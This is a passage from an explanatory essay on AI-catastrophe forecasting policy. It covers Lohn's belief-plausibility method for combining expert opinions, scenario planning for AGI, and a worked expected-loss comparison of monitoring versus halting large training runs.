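Lohn represents an expert's opinion with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N, so the gap between them is the ignorance, I. Probability is C ÷ (C + N).

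This can change what a disagreement is about. Lohn puts the probability of catastrophe at about 0.1% for the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study and about 25% for the worried experts, and shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then differ only over how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. Nobody asked them about this, so we can't tell whether they do.

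Lohn also has a way to handle an adviser of doubtful reliability. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, that gives 80% belief in the accused's guilt, and the other 20% counts as ignorance, not as evidence of innocence. Similarly, an analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to I.

Suppose one adviser says 1% and another says 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their opinions are [0.01, 0.99, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Yager's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes, combines them as follows:

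1. Support for catastrophe from both: 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002.
2. Support for no catastrophe from both: 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792.
3. Conflict between them: 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.206, which becomes ignorance.

Belief is then 0.2% and plausibility is 20.8% (0.2% + 20.6%). The table shows how much these figures depend on what the advisers meant by the part of their opinion that did not favour catastrophe.

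| How to read the two advisers | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| The same, but each adviser is only 30% reliable | 4.4% | 55.3% |
| The rest is ignorance | 20.8% | 100% |

The same two forecasts can therefore support a belief of 0.2% or 20%. Lohn recommends also asking advisers how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. This seems worth doing, since the answers would show which row applies.

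The method still requires knowing how reliable the advisers are. The 30% in the middle row is an assumption, and there is no record from which to estimate it. The result also depends on the choice of rule. Dempster's rule, which spreads the conflict over the other categories in proportion, gives a belief of 0.25% for the top row. This is lower than either adviser's own figure because the rule counts their doubts as independent evidence. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce strange results, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' figures for belief as of their probabilities. His main aim is to communicate uncertainty better, and he doesn't claim that the new numbers would be more accurate.

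### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of AGI to decide which futures to prepare for. Their April 2026 report, which language models largely drafted and the authors reviewed, brings together existing work, so its recommendations are proposals rather than findings. Defence planners prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult, such as a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable they are. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way.

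Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. A government can use technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and international forums whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on an early date, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is based on a late one. For policies that depend on the date, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance which events would prompt a review, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

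Scenario planning lets people who disagree about 2030 and 2050 work on the same plans. But planners still use rough probabilities when they decide that a scenario is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take them seriously if they forecast an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and no planner would prepare for that because they had published a number. Planners also have limited budgets. Hickman asks how a government should divide money between asteroids, climate change and AI, and a list of scenarios doesn't answer that. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that arguing from the possibility of a catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution.

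### Two advisers and one decision

Suppose a government has two advisers of unknown reliability. If it does nothing, one gives an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years a 1% chance and the other gives it 20%. The government could do nothing, monitor AI companies closely, or halt the largest training runs. Say that a catastrophe would cost 100 units. Monitoring costs 0.2 units and cuts the risk by 30%, while a halt costs 5 and cuts it by 80%. If p is the chance of catastrophe when the government does nothing, the expected losses are:

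- **Do nothing:** 100p
- **Monitor:** 0.2 + 70p
- **Halt:** 5 + 20p

| Option | If the 1% adviser is right | If the 20% adviser is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Monitor | **0.9** | 14.2 |
| Halt | 5.2 | **9.0** |

Monitoring beats doing nothing for any p above about 0.7%, which includes both advisers' estimates, so the government can start monitoring without deciding which adviser to believe. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. In this example, a 1% chance would justify monitoring but not a halt. Both advisers' estimates could also be much too high. At 0.12%, the sceptics' figure in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, doing nothing would be best, but monitoring would waste only about 0.16 units.

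Whether to halt depends on which adviser is right. Halting is better than monitoring only if p is above 9.6%, which requires giving the adviser who forecasts 20% more than about 45% of the weight. The government should halt if it gives that adviser 50% of the weight, but only monitor if it gives 40%. Neither adviser's record could justify choosing 50% over 40%.

The government might try to avoid weighting the advisers by choosing the option it would regret least in the worst case. If it halts and the 1% adviser is right, it loses 4.3 units more than necessary. If it only monitors and the 20% adviser is right, it loses 5.2 units more than necessary, so under this rule it should halt. But when two options are in contention and there are two possible probabilities, this rule always gives the same answer as weighting the advisers equally. The government has therefore implicitly given each adviser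 a weight of 50%, much as the Bayesian reply implies.

If the government gives the advisers equal weight, its best choice has an expected loss of 7.1 units. Learning which adviser was right before choosing would reduce this to 4.95, a gain of more than ten times the cost of monitoring. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's goal of reducing uncertainty, provided that some research can do so before the government has to choose.

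The value assigned to a catastrophe can matter more than the advisers' forecasts. If the government counts a catastrophe as 10,000 units, perhaps because it includes people who would never be born, halting beats monitoring whenever p is above about 0.1%, so even the 1% adviser's forecast supports a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. They worry that it would lead to drastic policies based on very little evidence.

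The other assumption is that a halt would cut the risk by 80%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, halting is worse than doing nothing at every value of p, whichever adviser the government believes. The 80% is also a conditional forecast, so scoring could never fully test it.
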